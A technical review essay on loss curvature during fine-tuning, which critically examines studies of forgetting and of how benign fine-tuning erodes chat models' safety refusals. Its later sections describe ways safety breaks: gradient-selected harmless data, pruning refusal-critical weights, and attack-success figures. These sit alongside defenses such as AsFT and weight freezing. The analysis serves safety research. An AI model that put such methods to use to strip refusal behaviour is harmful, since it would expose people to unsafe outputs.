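### Critical sharpness: how far an update can go

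Fine-tuning moves the weights along an update direction rather than deleting components. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues use critical sharpness to measure how far the weights can move before the loss rises. Critical sharpness equals 2/η, where η is the critical learning rate, the smallest learning rate at which the next step would raise the loss.

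The factor of 2 comes from the stability threshold described earlier. On a parabola with curvature λ, the critical learning rate is 2/λ, so critical sharpness equals λ. For a quadratic loss with many directions, critical sharpness under gradient descent is the curvature along the gradient, so it can't exceed the top eigenvalue.

A search finds the critical learning rate by running the model forward, without any second derivatives:

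1. Start from a guess. Keep doubling it if the loss falls, or halving it if the loss rises, until the critical rate lies between two values.
2. Test the midpoint and keep the half of the interval that contains the critical rate. Repeat until the two ends are within about 6% of each other.

For the earlier loss 5x² + 0.05y² at the point (1, 1), the search starts with a step size of 0.15, which lowers the loss. A step size of 0.3 raises it. Four midpoint tests narrow the interval to between 0.197 and 0.206. The middle of this interval gives a critical sharpness of 9.9, close to the top eigenvalue of 10, after six evaluations of the loss. In practice, the search takes five or six forward passes because the answer from the previous training step is a good first guess.

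This made it possible to track curvature through all of OLMo-2 7B's training. Critical sharpness fell quickly at first, then rose through the rest of pretraining and the shorter stage after it, which used selected data.

### Watching one task while training on another

Relative critical sharpness measures how an update computed on one task affects the loss on another. For example, if the update trains the model on math, the relative critical learning rate is the smallest learning rate at which that update would raise the loss on web text. Relative critical sharpness is again 2 divided by this rate.

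Kalra and colleagues computed updates from mixtures of math data and DCLM, the web text used to pretrain OLMo-2. When the mixture was mostly math, relative critical sharpness was about ten times as high for web text as for the other tasks they measured. Adding web text lowered that value, but as the mixture approached pure web text, the values for math and general knowledge rose. The curves crossed at about 70% web text, the mixture that allowed the largest step before any of the tasks got worse.

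They interpret a high value as a sign that the watched task's loss is sharp along the update, but it can also mean that the two tasks agree less about which way to go. For a quadratic loss, relative critical sharpness is

(ΔᵀHΔ) / (Δ · g),

where Δ is the direction that the step subtracts from the weights, and H and g are the Hessian and gradient of the watched task. Suppose ΔᵀHΔ is 10 and Δ · g is 0.1. The result is 100. If Δ · g falls to 0.01, the result is 1,000, although the curvature hasn't changed. If the update raises the watched loss from the very start, the critical learning rate is zero and the relative sharpness is infinite, however flat the loss is.

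Kalra and colleagues then trained the model on a billion tokens of each mixture at several learning rates. GSM8K scores were usually highest with little web text and a learning rate above the critical value, where they describe the model as leaving the pretrained basin. MMLU scores were highest when the learning rate stayed below the critical value. The best compromise used about 60% web text, close to the predicted 70%.

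This basin differs somewhat from the kind found by adding random noise. Its edge is the farthest a single step can go from the pretrained model, but the training runs took about 16,000 steps. A run with a small learning rate could cross that distance gradually, and one with a large learning rate could turn back. The runs outside the basin also learned faster and were trained on more math. The experiment therefore shows that the best settings for math and general knowledge differ, but it doesn't show that leaving the basin itself improves math.

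### Slope or curvature?

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) estimates forgetting with the quadratic term, which is half the squared distance moved times the curvature along the fine-tuning direction. It omits the slope because long pretraining makes the gradient of the pretraining loss small, but the slope of the loss on a single skill may still be large.

*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility*, a 2026 study, fine-tuned a model on a narrow dataset mixed with pretraining data, then resumed training on pretraining data alone. As the fine-tuned behavior faded, the study measured how much of the change in fine-tuning loss at each step came from the slope and how much came from the curvature.

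Suppose a step of length 0.1 goes in a direction where the fine-tuning loss has a slope of −0.1 and a curvature of 10. The slope contributes −0.01 and the curvature +0.05, so the loss rises by 0.04, even though moving in this direction initially lowers the loss on both objectives. The study found that curvature mattered more when the original mixture contained a larger share of fine-tuning data. In such cases, further training can erase a behavior even when the gradients don't conflict.

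The experiments used Pythia-70M, which has about a hundredth as many weights as OLMo-2 7B, so the balance could be different in larger models. Results from somewhat larger models do suggest the opposite. In *A Step Towards Forgetting*, Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026) taught models to classify the sentiment of a text and then its news topic. In Pythia-410M and SmolLM2-135M, they examined 19 single updates that raised the loss on the old task by more than 0.05 nats. The slope accounted for most of the rise in 17 of them, and curvature added substantially to the rise in the other two. In Qwen3-0.6B, the slope was dominant in both large increases they sampled.

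The two studies are compatible because they cover different situations. A model trained on a high concentration of fine-tuning data may fit it so well that the slope of its loss is close to zero, leaving curvature as the main term. Small increases may also behave differently from large ones. In one of the Pythia-410M runs, the slopes summed over all 128 updates predicted that one part of the old task's loss would fall by 0.46 nats, but it rose by 0.14 because effects that the slopes don't capture added up over the updates.

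Ruscio and colleagues also show that a model can lose a skill in two ways: it can stop giving the old task's answers, or it can get worse at choosing among them. The probability of a correct answer is the probability of giving any of the old answers multiplied by the probability of choosing the right one among them. In all 18 runs, the models became less likely to give any of the old answers, but in 16 they got better at choosing among them. Three Pythia runs ended with no correct answers on the sentiment task because the models had stopped producing the old answers, though they could still tell positive reviews from negative ones. When the researchers restricted the choice to the two old answers, these models were right 63%, 78% and 81% of the time.

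These two probabilities have different gradients, so one update can lower the first and raise the second. Adam also moves the weights partly along the current gradient and partly along a running average of earlier ones, and these two parts can have opposite effects. In all 13 runs that Ruscio and colleagues analyzed, when the effects were summed over training, the earlier gradients made the old answers less likely and the current gradient made them more likely.

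### Does capability have one geometry?

The clearest evidence comes from comparing two edits to OLMo-2 7B. The K-FAC edit and BalancedSubnet raised perplexity by similar amounts but damaged different skills. All scores below are percentages.

| Test | Original | K-FAC edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
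| Trivia without a source | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Formal fallacies | 54.0 | 52.0 | 45.2 |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 84.0 | 83.2 | 66.4 |
| Order of adjectives | 77.2 | 72.8 | 58.8 |

The K-FAC edit harmed arithmetic and facts most, while BalancedSubnet harmed logic and language tasks most, even though the two edits had the same effect on ordinary text. If all skills depended on the same directions in the same proportions, both edits should have damaged these skills about equally. Part of this difference may not reflect lost skill, because BalancedSubnet trains the model to fail on memorized text, and the edited model sometimes repeats a single word when a prompt resembles such text, which could lower some scores. But that can't explain why the K-FAC edit spared logic and damaged arithmetic. The specialists that Gan and Isola found with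 random noise, which were better at some tasks and worse at others, also suggest that skills depend on partly different directions.

Skills also share some directions. The sharpest K-FAC directions are those that many inputs use, and the worst-case perturbations in Chen and colleagues' experiments destroyed every skill at once. This suggests that most skills need a small set of shared directions, while particular skills also depend on many narrow ones that look flat in the average. How much any two skills overlap is still unknown. Measuring it would require a separate Fisher matrix for each skill, computed on enough examples to compare the matrices' leading eigenvectors.

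## The argument that safety rests on a few sharp directions

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data often makes it answer harmful requests that it used to refuse. This is puzzling if refusal depends on a few sensitive weight directions, because an update computed from, say, math problems should barely move the weights along them. In the earlier million-weight model, a random step has only a hundred-thousandth of its squared length in the ten sharp directions.

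Springer and colleagues propose that fine-tuning starts out nearly perpendicular to the directions that matter for safety, but its path then bends into them. They call the resulting loss of safety "structurally inevitable" wherever their conditions hold. Guo and colleagues also connect the damage to a few concentrated directions, but locate it in the model's last layers.

### How much damage harmless data does

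The damage varies widely. Guo and colleagues trained all the weights of two chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on 100 examples from Alpaca, and measured attack success on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests. One version of Llama refused every request before this training and answered 85.7% afterward. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller effects with other data. The attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 1.5% to 7.6% after training on grade-school math, and to 30.9% after training on summaries of chats.

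Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, blame poor training settings for the loss of safety during fine-tuning. When they trained Llama 2 7B on Dolly, an instruction dataset, better choices of learning rate, batch size and number of steps reduced the attack success rate from 16% to about 5%, and the model still followed instructions about as well. With 15,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, the attack success rate was zero.

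When Kim and colleagues trained Llama 2 at a learning rate of 0.00005, the highest they tried on that model, attack success stayed high however long they trained. Guo and colleagues used the same rate. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) also reports that harmfulness rises to a plateau at higher rates. A good explanation of why safety fails therefore also has to account for the many cases in which safety holds.

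### The three premises

Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the original weights and H the Hessian of that loss. Let F be the Fisher matrix on prompts that call for some safety skill, such as refusal, and let P keep only the part of a vector that lies along F's top d eigenvectors. The alignment instability condition of Springer and colleagues has three parts:

- Concentration: the top d eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the rest add up to at most a small number ε.
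- Initial perpendicularity: Pg has length at most ε, so the first step hardly touches the sensitive directions.
- Bending: F^½PHg has length at least γ.

The vector Hg in the last premise is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along g. The factor F^½ multiplies each component of Hg by the square root of the corresponding Fisher eigenvalue, so γ measures only the part of this change that affects safety.

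The derivation treats training as a smooth flow downhill, with time t equal to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps:

1. The weights start moving with velocity −g.
2. As they move, the velocity changes at the rate Hg. After a short time t, the weights have moved by about −tg + ½t²Hg.
3. If Pg is zero, only the second term moves the weights along the sensitive directions, so this drift grows as t².
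4. Safety loss is half the curvature times the squared drift, which gives at least ½(½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8.

Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, both starting at zero. The fine-tuning loss is −y − 0.1xy, and the safety loss is 50x². At the start, the fine-tuning loss has no slope along x, so training moves only y. But as y grows, the term −0.1xy creates a slope along x, so x rises too. Early on, at training time t, y is about t and x is about 0.05t².

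| Time t | Drift in x | Safety loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0125 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 |

Doubling the training time multiplies the safety loss by 16. Without the xy term, x would never move and the model would stay safe.

The path can bend into safety's sensitive directions only if these are not also principal directions of the fine-tuning loss. If a sensitive direction v were an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue κ, the component of Hg along v would be κ(g · v). This is zero when g is perpendicular to v, so the path would not bend toward v.

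There is also no obvious reason for Hg to point toward the sensitive directions. Like g, it is one direction among billions, so the high-dimensional argument that g is harmless applies equally to Hg if Hg is unrelated to those directions. The theorem assumes that the gradient turns toward them, so we still need to explain why it would turn toward the directions that affect safety in particular.

### Testing the derivation

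Springer and colleagues state the final growth rate as λγ²t⁴, which counts the safety curvature twice. In the example, the curvature along x is λ = 100 and Hg is (0.1, 0), so γ is √100 × 0.1 = 1, and γ²/8 gives the correct coefficient of 0.125. Multiplying by λ would make it 12.5. λ belongs in the formula only if γ is defined without F^½, as it is in the paper's informal summary. The proof in the appendix gives γ²t⁴, without λ.

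The fourth-power growth is also visible only if the first gradient is very close to perpendicular to the sensitive directions. An overlap of ε moves the weights a distance εt along a sensitive direction, which adds quadratic growth of ½κε²t², where κ is the safety curvature in that direction. This quadratic term is larger than the fourth-power term until t = 2ε√κ/γ. In the example, where the gradient has length 1, a cosine of 0.01 with the sensitive direction makes the two terms equal at t = 0.2, when each is only 0.0002 nats. If the cosine is 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees, they are not equal until t = 2, when each is 2 nats and the model has probably stopped refusing.

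Two directions can be related even when the cosine between them is small. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) compared fine-tuning gradients with the direction from a model's aligned weights back to its pretrained weights, and found cosines of about 0.006 even when the two were significantly related. In a model with a billion weights, unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.00003, so 0.006 is about 200 times what would be expected by chance.

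The choice of optimizer also affects whether fine-tuning moves the weights along a sensitive direction. Adam's first step moves every weight by about the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. A gradient of (3, −1) is perpendicular to the direction (1, 3), but Adam's first step would go along (−1, 1), which is about 63 degrees from that direction. Ordinary fine-tuning with Adam can therefore move the weights along a sensitive direction from the first step, without their path having to bend toward it.

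A more serious problem is that the quadratic formula for safety loss has an error that can be proportional to the cube of the total distance moved. Most of the movement is along g and grows in proportion to t, so the error can grow as t³. The proof subtracts this error from a term in t⁴. When t is small, t³ is larger than t⁴, so the bound guarantees nothing in the early period it is meant to describe.

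Changing the safety loss in the example to 50(x − 0.05y²)² shows that the gap in the argument is real. The curvature at the start and the path of the weights stay the same, so all three premises still hold with the same γ. But 0.05y² grows as fast as x along this path and cancels it, so the safety loss at t = 1 is below 0.000001 nats, compared with 0.125 before. With a plus sign instead of the minus sign, it would be 0.5 nats.

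The reason is that the sensitive direction turns as the weights move, which can matter as much as the bending of the path. Springer and colleagues discuss this turning in an appendix, where the fourth-power result holds only if the bending outweighs the turning. Their main text describes the turning as a minor correction.

### After the early stage

Even if the fourth-power law is correct, it would describe only the start of training, and attack success often stops rising soon afterward. Guo and colleagues used DPO to train one version of Llama to refuse. The attack success rate against it was 67.0% after further training on 100 Alpaca examples and 67.9% after 5,000.

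Safety can also recover during training. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four chat models on five harmless datasets. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and adds the product of small trained matrices to them. Harmfulness generally rose in the first two passes through the data and then fell. By the fifth pass, both 8-billion-weight models were about as safe as at the start, and only the smallest model was less safe on average.

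Some of the apparent damage in that study came from the measurement. Models trained on multiple-choice or yes/no questions began answering harmful requests with a single letter or word, and the safety classifier Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe.

Springer and colleagues argue that a fourth-power law explains why safety seems to fail suddenly. But a smooth loss of any shape can produce a sudden jump in a pass/fail score, as in the earlier model of benchmark cliffs. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful examples, and attack success rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps and 87.9% after six. Training on harmful examples directly reduces refusal, so the training path did not have to bend to cause this collapse.

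### The overlap score

Springer and colleagues test the concentration premise and whether finished updates overlap with the sensitive directions. They don't measure the angle of the first gradient or the bending term, which they say would take too much computation. But Hg is a single Hessian-vector product, which the finite-difference method described earlier computes from two gradients. The squared length of F^½Hg is then the average of (s · Hg)² over the safety examples, where s is the gradient of an answer's log-probability. Since the 100 safety gradients are already available, estimating the bending term should be feasible.

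Their overlap score is

ΔᵀFΔ,

where Δ is the change that fine-tuning made to a weight matrix. They compress Δ and F with the same random projection and average the scores within each layer. The result estimates twice the safety loss that the quadratic formula predicts. It requires a finished update, so it can warn a developer before any safety test but not before training.

Two small chat models, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, were fine-tuned on seven datasets. A judge model rated their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful). Before fine-tuning, Qwen scored 1.24 and Llama scored 1.11.

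| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, all weights | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| Grade-school math, 100 examples | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 selected examples | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
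| Answers to harmful requests | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

When they trained all the weights, the overlap score was high for the two bad-advice datasets and the openly harmful one, and much lower for the three benign ones. The exception was the selected Alpaca examples, ordinary instructions that other researchers had picked because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. Training on these examples damaged both models badly, but their overlap score did not clearly differ from the scores of the benign datasets.

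Although this exception is only one dataset of seven, it matters because the selected Alpaca examples are the clearest case of harmless content that breaks safety, which is what the theory is supposed to explain. Bad medical advice teaches bad behavior directly, so its harm can be explained without a bending path. Math is also difficult for the theory, since training on it made Qwen almost as harmful as bad advice did, even though its overlap was low.

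The score also grows with the square of the update's length, so a high score may reflect a long update rather than a dangerous direction. Shiromani's leverage corrects for length, so it would distinguish these two cases.

With LoRA, the score did not track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA changes the model's leading directions, or that its restricted updates strengthen the bending. The second suggestion can't be right as stated, because the score uses the finished update, which already includes any drift that bending caused. If the score is still wrong, either the quadratic formula or the estimate of F is inaccurate. LoRA also left Llama's harmfulness at 1.10 on two datasets, so fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe.

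### Concentration and re-sharpening

Guo and colleagues compared the empirical Fisher for refusals with one for an ordinary skill (answering the science quiz SciQ), which the overlap experiments did not do. They also gave some models extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals.

| Measurement | Safety | Science quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Top direction's share of measured curvature | 0.491 | 0.271 |
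| Top five directions' share | 0.657 | 0.516 |
| Top direction's share in the second-to-last layer | 0.718 | 0.223 |
| Change in the last layer's top eigenvalue after 100 benign examples | 11.2 times | 1.2 times |

The first three rows describe the original chat model. Extra safety training reduced the top safety eigenvalue a hundredfold. Benign fine-tuning then reduced it further in the middle layers but raised it in the last ones, an increase that Guo and colleagues call re-sharpening. The last row is for the matrix that produces the output of the last MLP layer.

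They conclude that safety training mostly teaches a model to route its internal representation of a harmful request to a refusal, and that benign fine-tuning disrupts this routing near the output. This would explain why fine-tuning makes safety collapse but only slightly weakens other abilities. All figures below are percentages.

| Model | Attack success before | After 100 Alpaca examples, all weights | After the same examples, LoRA | MMLU before | MMLU after, all weights |
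|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 68.6 | 55.0 |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 66.5 | 52.5 |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 63.1 | 47.2 |
| Qwen, original | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 74.3 | 69.7 |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0 | 72.4 | 0.1 | 74.0 | 70.9 |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 73.7 | 68.7 |

The contrast is clear in Qwen but less so in Llama. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, and the Llama models lost 31% to 42% of their margin above that. In these models, 100 harmless examples substantially damaged other abilities as well as refusal.

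Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched those of harmful data, then trained Llama on the 100 that matched least. Attack success still reached 53% to 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. This fits the idea that an update can do harm even if it doesn't initially point toward harmful behavior. But the ranking was only relative, so the lowest-ranked examples may still have overlapped with the sensitive directions.

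### Uniform refusals and confident models

As noted earlier, near-identical refusals could by themselves make the safety matrix look more concentrated. Qi and colleagues found that Llama 2's chat version opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96% of its answers to HEx-PHI. In the earlier example of 100 equally long gradients with pairwise cosine c, the top direction's share of the 64 largest eigenvalues is

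(1 + 99c) / (64 + 36c).

In this simple model, a cosine of 0.37 gives the 0.491 found for safety, and 0.18 gives the 0.271 found for the quiz. Refusals would only have to be about twice as similar to each other as quiz answers are to explain the difference. For both tasks, the model puts too little curvature in the second to fifth directions, so the real matrices have more structure than the model includes.

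Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence that refusal gradients are alike. They compared the directions in one refusal's gradient with those in the average gradient of 256 refusals and found an overlap of 0.75 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the average of many gradients may span most of the available directions. If it does, any example would score high unless the comparison keeps only the leading directions.

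A drop in the model's confidence could account for much of the change in scale. In the earlier model with one refusal score, the empirical Fisher is proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the probability of refusing. A fall in p from 0.95 to 0.83 raises the empirical Fisher by a factor of 11.2, even if the score is no more sensitive to the weights than before. Quiz accuracy fell much less than refusal did, so we would expect a smaller rise for the quiz.

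But confidence can't easily explain the pattern across layers. A fall in p multiplies every layer's curvature by the same factor, whereas the measured curvature rose in the last layers and fell in the middle ones. How the layers affect refusal probably changed, though we can't infer how much from the size of the increase.

### Is re-sharpening a cause?

Guo and colleagues measured re-sharpening after safety had already collapsed, and the curvature at the end of a path can't explain why the weights moved there. Re-sharpening may be an effect of the collapse rather than its cause, since a fall in the probability of refusing is enough to raise the empirical Fisher. Measuring curvature and attack success after each step would show which changes first.

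Only the curvature before fine-tuning could make a model fragile, and the results for it fit the theory poorly. If curvature falls a hundredfold, a model should be able to move ten times as far before it loses the same amount of safety. But the Llama models with extra safety training reached attack success rates of 85.7% and 59.6%, compared with 75.4% for the original.

In the one-score model, the loss can be flat around a refusal that is still easy to break. Raising the probability of refusing from 0.95 to 0.99 lowers the empirical Fisher 25-fold, which suggests that the model can move five times as far before it stops refusing. But the score has to fall by 2.9 to bring the probability from 0.95 to 0.5, and by 4.6 to bring it there from 0.99, which is only 1.6 times as far. The loss gets steeper away from a confident refusal, so a small eigenvalue at the start is a poor guide to the distance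 to failure.

Springer and colleagues attribute fragility to sharp curvature in a well-aligned model, while Guo and colleagues find that alignment makes the curvature small. Both find the curvature concentrated in a few directions, so there is better evidence that these directions are few than that they are sharp.

Other results fit poorly with re-sharpening as a general mechanism. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that the loss landscape for harmful content keeps its structure after fine-tuning, although its method covers only LoRA's added weights. Guo and colleagues credit LoRA and adaptive sharpness-aware minimization with keeping curvature near the output low. They infer this from the attack success rate, and LoRA may help just by changing the model less. LoRA's protection also weakened with more data, and attack success in the Llama models reached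 31% to 59% after 5,000 examples.

### Patching the last layer

Guo and colleagues looked for a cause more directly by copying internal states between a safety-trained model and its fine-tuned version. A transformer passes a vector from layer to layer at each token position, and each layer adds to it. At the position that produces the first token of the answer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's vector with the safety-trained model's vector from the same layer. Then they measured the refusal margin, which is the highest score of any refusal token minus the highest score of any compliance token.

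Copying the vector after the last layer from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the lost margin. Copying it the other way made the safety-trained model's margin negative. Guo and colleagues conclude that the computation in the last layer is the main cause of the change in behavior.

The result doesn't support that conclusion, because the vector after the last layer already includes the effects of every earlier layer. The model then only normalizes this vector and multiplies it by one matrix to get token scores. If fine-tuning had not changed the weights used in those two steps, the copy would have restored exactly 100% of the margin no matter where the damage had occurred.

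They also found that copying had a larger effect in later layers, but this is partly a result of the method, because after an early copy the remaining layers still read unpatched information from the other token positions. A better test would swap the weights of one block of layers at a time, as Zheng and colleagues did with their programming models, and see which swap restores refusal.

In a more informative measurement, they decoded the vector after each layer as if it were the final layer's output. In the fine-tuned model, the score for refusal tokens still rose through the middle and late layers, but the score for compliance tokens rose earlier and went higher. So at least part of the refusal signal survived fine-tuning, but a stronger compliance signal outweighed it.

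### How easily refusal comes back

Fine-tuned models quickly learn to refuse again. Guo and colleagues brought attack success back to zero with ten safety examples after training on 100 benign examples, and with 50 safety examples after training on 5,000 benign ones. But in the versions with 10,000 safety examples, the repair lowered BoolQ scores by 11 points in Llama and 13 in Qwen when all the weights were trained.

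After fine-tuning on harmful data, Llama 3.1 8B had an attack success rate of 95.5%. Zhang and colleagues then trained it for ten passes on a single example, a refusal to explain how to bypass security checks. This reduced the rate to zero, with almost no loss on the tasks they tested. Refusals about narrower subjects worked less well on Llama 2, where one about malware left the rate at 16.4%.

Guo and colleagues also restored some refusals without changing any weights, by making the model begin its answer with "I'm sorry". This reduced attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. They argue that a fixed opening adds no knowledge about safety, so the model must have kept that knowledge.

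Models that never had safety training respond in the same way. When Qi and colleagues began the pretrained Llama 2 7B's answers with "I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 16.4%. With "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. A model can learn from ordinary text that help rarely follows an apology, so the prefix test doesn't show that anything from safety training survived.

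The same doubt applies to recovery from a few examples, since a model that had never learned to refuse might learn just as quickly. Training a pretrained model on the same ten refusals would help settle this. If the pretrained model needed many more examples to reach the same attack success rate, the fine-tuned model must have kept something that made refusal easier to learn.

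## Whether safety has directions of its own

Several defenses try to find the "safety directions" in a model's weights and keep fine-tuning from moving along them. They rely on three claims:

- Concentration: a few weight directions have most of the effect on refusal.
- Separation: those directions have little effect on the model's capabilities.
- Protection: fine-tuning can avoid those directions and still teach the model as much.

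The Fisher matrices for refusals are evidence only of concentration, which implies neither of the other claims. Suppose a model has three weights, x, y and z, and the loss on refusals is 50x². If the loss on math problems is also 50x², refusal is concentrated in x but not separate from math. If the math loss is 50y² instead, the two are separate, but protecting refusals can still slow the learning of a new task. For example, if the new task's loss has a slope of −0.1 along both x and z, holding x fixed to protect refusals halves the rate at which small gradient steps improve the new task.

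Fine-tuning can also preserve safety with little loss of task progress even if safety has no directions of its own. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports that the gradients of the task loss and the safety loss conflict (have a negative dot product) in a large share of fine-tuning steps. Unrelated gradients would conflict about half the time by chance, so the size of the conflict matters more than its frequency. Removing the conflicting part of the task gradient reduces the step's progress on the task by a fraction equal to the squared cosine between the two gradients, which is 1% for a cosine of −0.1 and 49% for −0.7.

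Some evidence that safety is concentrated in a few directions is also weaker than it looks. Zhang and colleagues, who restored refusal with a single example, found that the safety gradient of a weight matrix has only a few large singular values. But the gradient's rank can't exceed the number of tokens in the example. A 50-token example gives a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix a gradient of rank at most 50, whether the example is a refusal or a math problem.

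### Removing and freezing weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, provided the first influential evidence that safety is partly separate from general ability in a model's weights. They estimated how much each weight in Llama 2's chat models mattered for refusing harmful requests and for following ordinary instructions. About 3% of the weights mattered for refusal but not much for ordinary instructions. Removing them disabled most refusals and had a much smaller effect on general ability.

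However, the effect on general ability was large enough to matter. The original model had an average accuracy of 58% on six standard tests, and Wei and colleagues treat anything above 50% as reasonable. Guessing would score about 37.5%, so a model at 50% has lost nearly 40% of the original's margin above chance.

The weights that mattered most for refusal overlapped with those that mattered for ordinary instructions. Removing the refusal weights without first excluding the shared ones reduced accuracy to about 35%, no better than guessing. The overlap was smaller in MLP layers than in attention layers. The study therefore supports limited separation, in which refusal depends partly on weights that the whole model needs and partly on a small set specific to refusal.

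Wei and colleagues also tested protection by freezing the weights that mattered most for safety and fine-tuning the rest on Alpaca.

| Share of weights frozen | Attack success after 10 examples | After 50 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing helped only when training was very short. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism. A simpler possibility is that freezing individual weights doesn't block a direction that combines many of them. If a sensitive direction is spread evenly over all the weights, freezing two-thirds of them still leaves a direction with a third of the original curvature. The experiment didn't test a defense that blocks such directions themselves.

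### The narrow safety basin

In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for a direction in which the weights can move safely. They subtract the weights of the base model, which has had no safety training, from those of the chat model, and call the result the alignment direction. They get a harmful direction by fine-tuning the chat model on harmful data. Then they measure how far the weights can move along each direction before safety falls below a threshold.

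| Model | Tolerated distance, alignment direction | Tolerated distance, harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

Yang and colleagues call this long, thin region a "narrow safety basin". The measurements show that safety is much more fragile along the harmful direction than along the alignment direction. For a quadratic loss, a 13-fold difference in distance would mean a roughly 170-fold difference in curvature.

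They also found that the harmful direction is nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction, and concluded that "any deviation into the orthogonal space risks falling off a 'safety cliff'". But being perpendicular can't be what makes the harmful direction dangerous, because almost every direction in weight space is nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction, and chat models tolerate long moves in random directions.

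Yang and colleagues reply to part of this objection by measuring the average cosine between updates and the alignment direction. It was 0.0006 for harmful updates and 0.0085 for random ones, which they take as a sign that harmful updates are unusually perpendicular. The corresponding angles are 89.96 and 89.51 degrees. Both kinds of update have more than 99.99% of their squared length perpendicular to the alignment direction, so the difference can't explain why one is harmful and the other isn't.

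The random cosines are also hard to interpret. In a model with seven billion weights, a random direction should have a typical cosine of about 0.00001 with any fixed direction, and the value should vary a lot between draws. The reported values are about 700 times as large and nearly identical across six draws. They may be averages over many small blocks of weights.

Another problem is that moving the chat model's weights far enough backward along the alignment direction turns it into the base model, which lacks safety training. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning erodes safety by moving the weights along a persistent direction that early training determines. If that direction leads back toward the base model, a defense that allows free movement along the alignment direction does not block the most dangerous change to the weights.

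### What the AsFT penalty does

AsFT is also the name of Yang and colleagues' defense. It adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

task loss + λ‖Δ⊥‖²,

where Δ⊥ is the part of the weight change that is perpendicular to the alignment direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

If the alignment direction is a single direction, as the formula implies, penalizing the part of the weight change perpendicular to it is almost the same as penalizing the whole change. For an update whose cosine with the alignment direction is 0.0006, the perpendicular part contains 99.99996% of the squared length. AsFT may therefore work mainly by keeping the weights close to where they started, which would protect safety whichever direction it left unpenalized.

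Yang and colleagues tried to rule this out by penalizing movement along the alignment direction instead, and harmful answers remained common. But this penalty applies to less than a millionth of a typical harmful update's squared length, so it could hardly have affected training. A better control would penalize all movement perpendicular to a random direction. If that worked equally well, the alignment direction would have nothing to do with the result.

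The AsFT defense did reduce harm with little loss in task performance. In one test, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on grade-school math with 10% harmful examples mixed in. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave unsafe answers to 56.0% of harmful requests and solved 23.8% of the math problems. With AsFT, these figures were 14.4% and 26.0%. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang et al., 2026) reports 3.6% and 28.0% for GuardSpace, a defense that combines a safety-sensitive subspace with a restriction on updates.

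These results are evidence that AsFT protects safety when the training data contain harmful examples, but weaker evidence that it does so when the data are harmless. When Yang and colleagues trained the model to classify news articles without any harmful examples, it gave unsafe answers to only 2.4% of requests without a defense, compared with 1.6% under AsFT.

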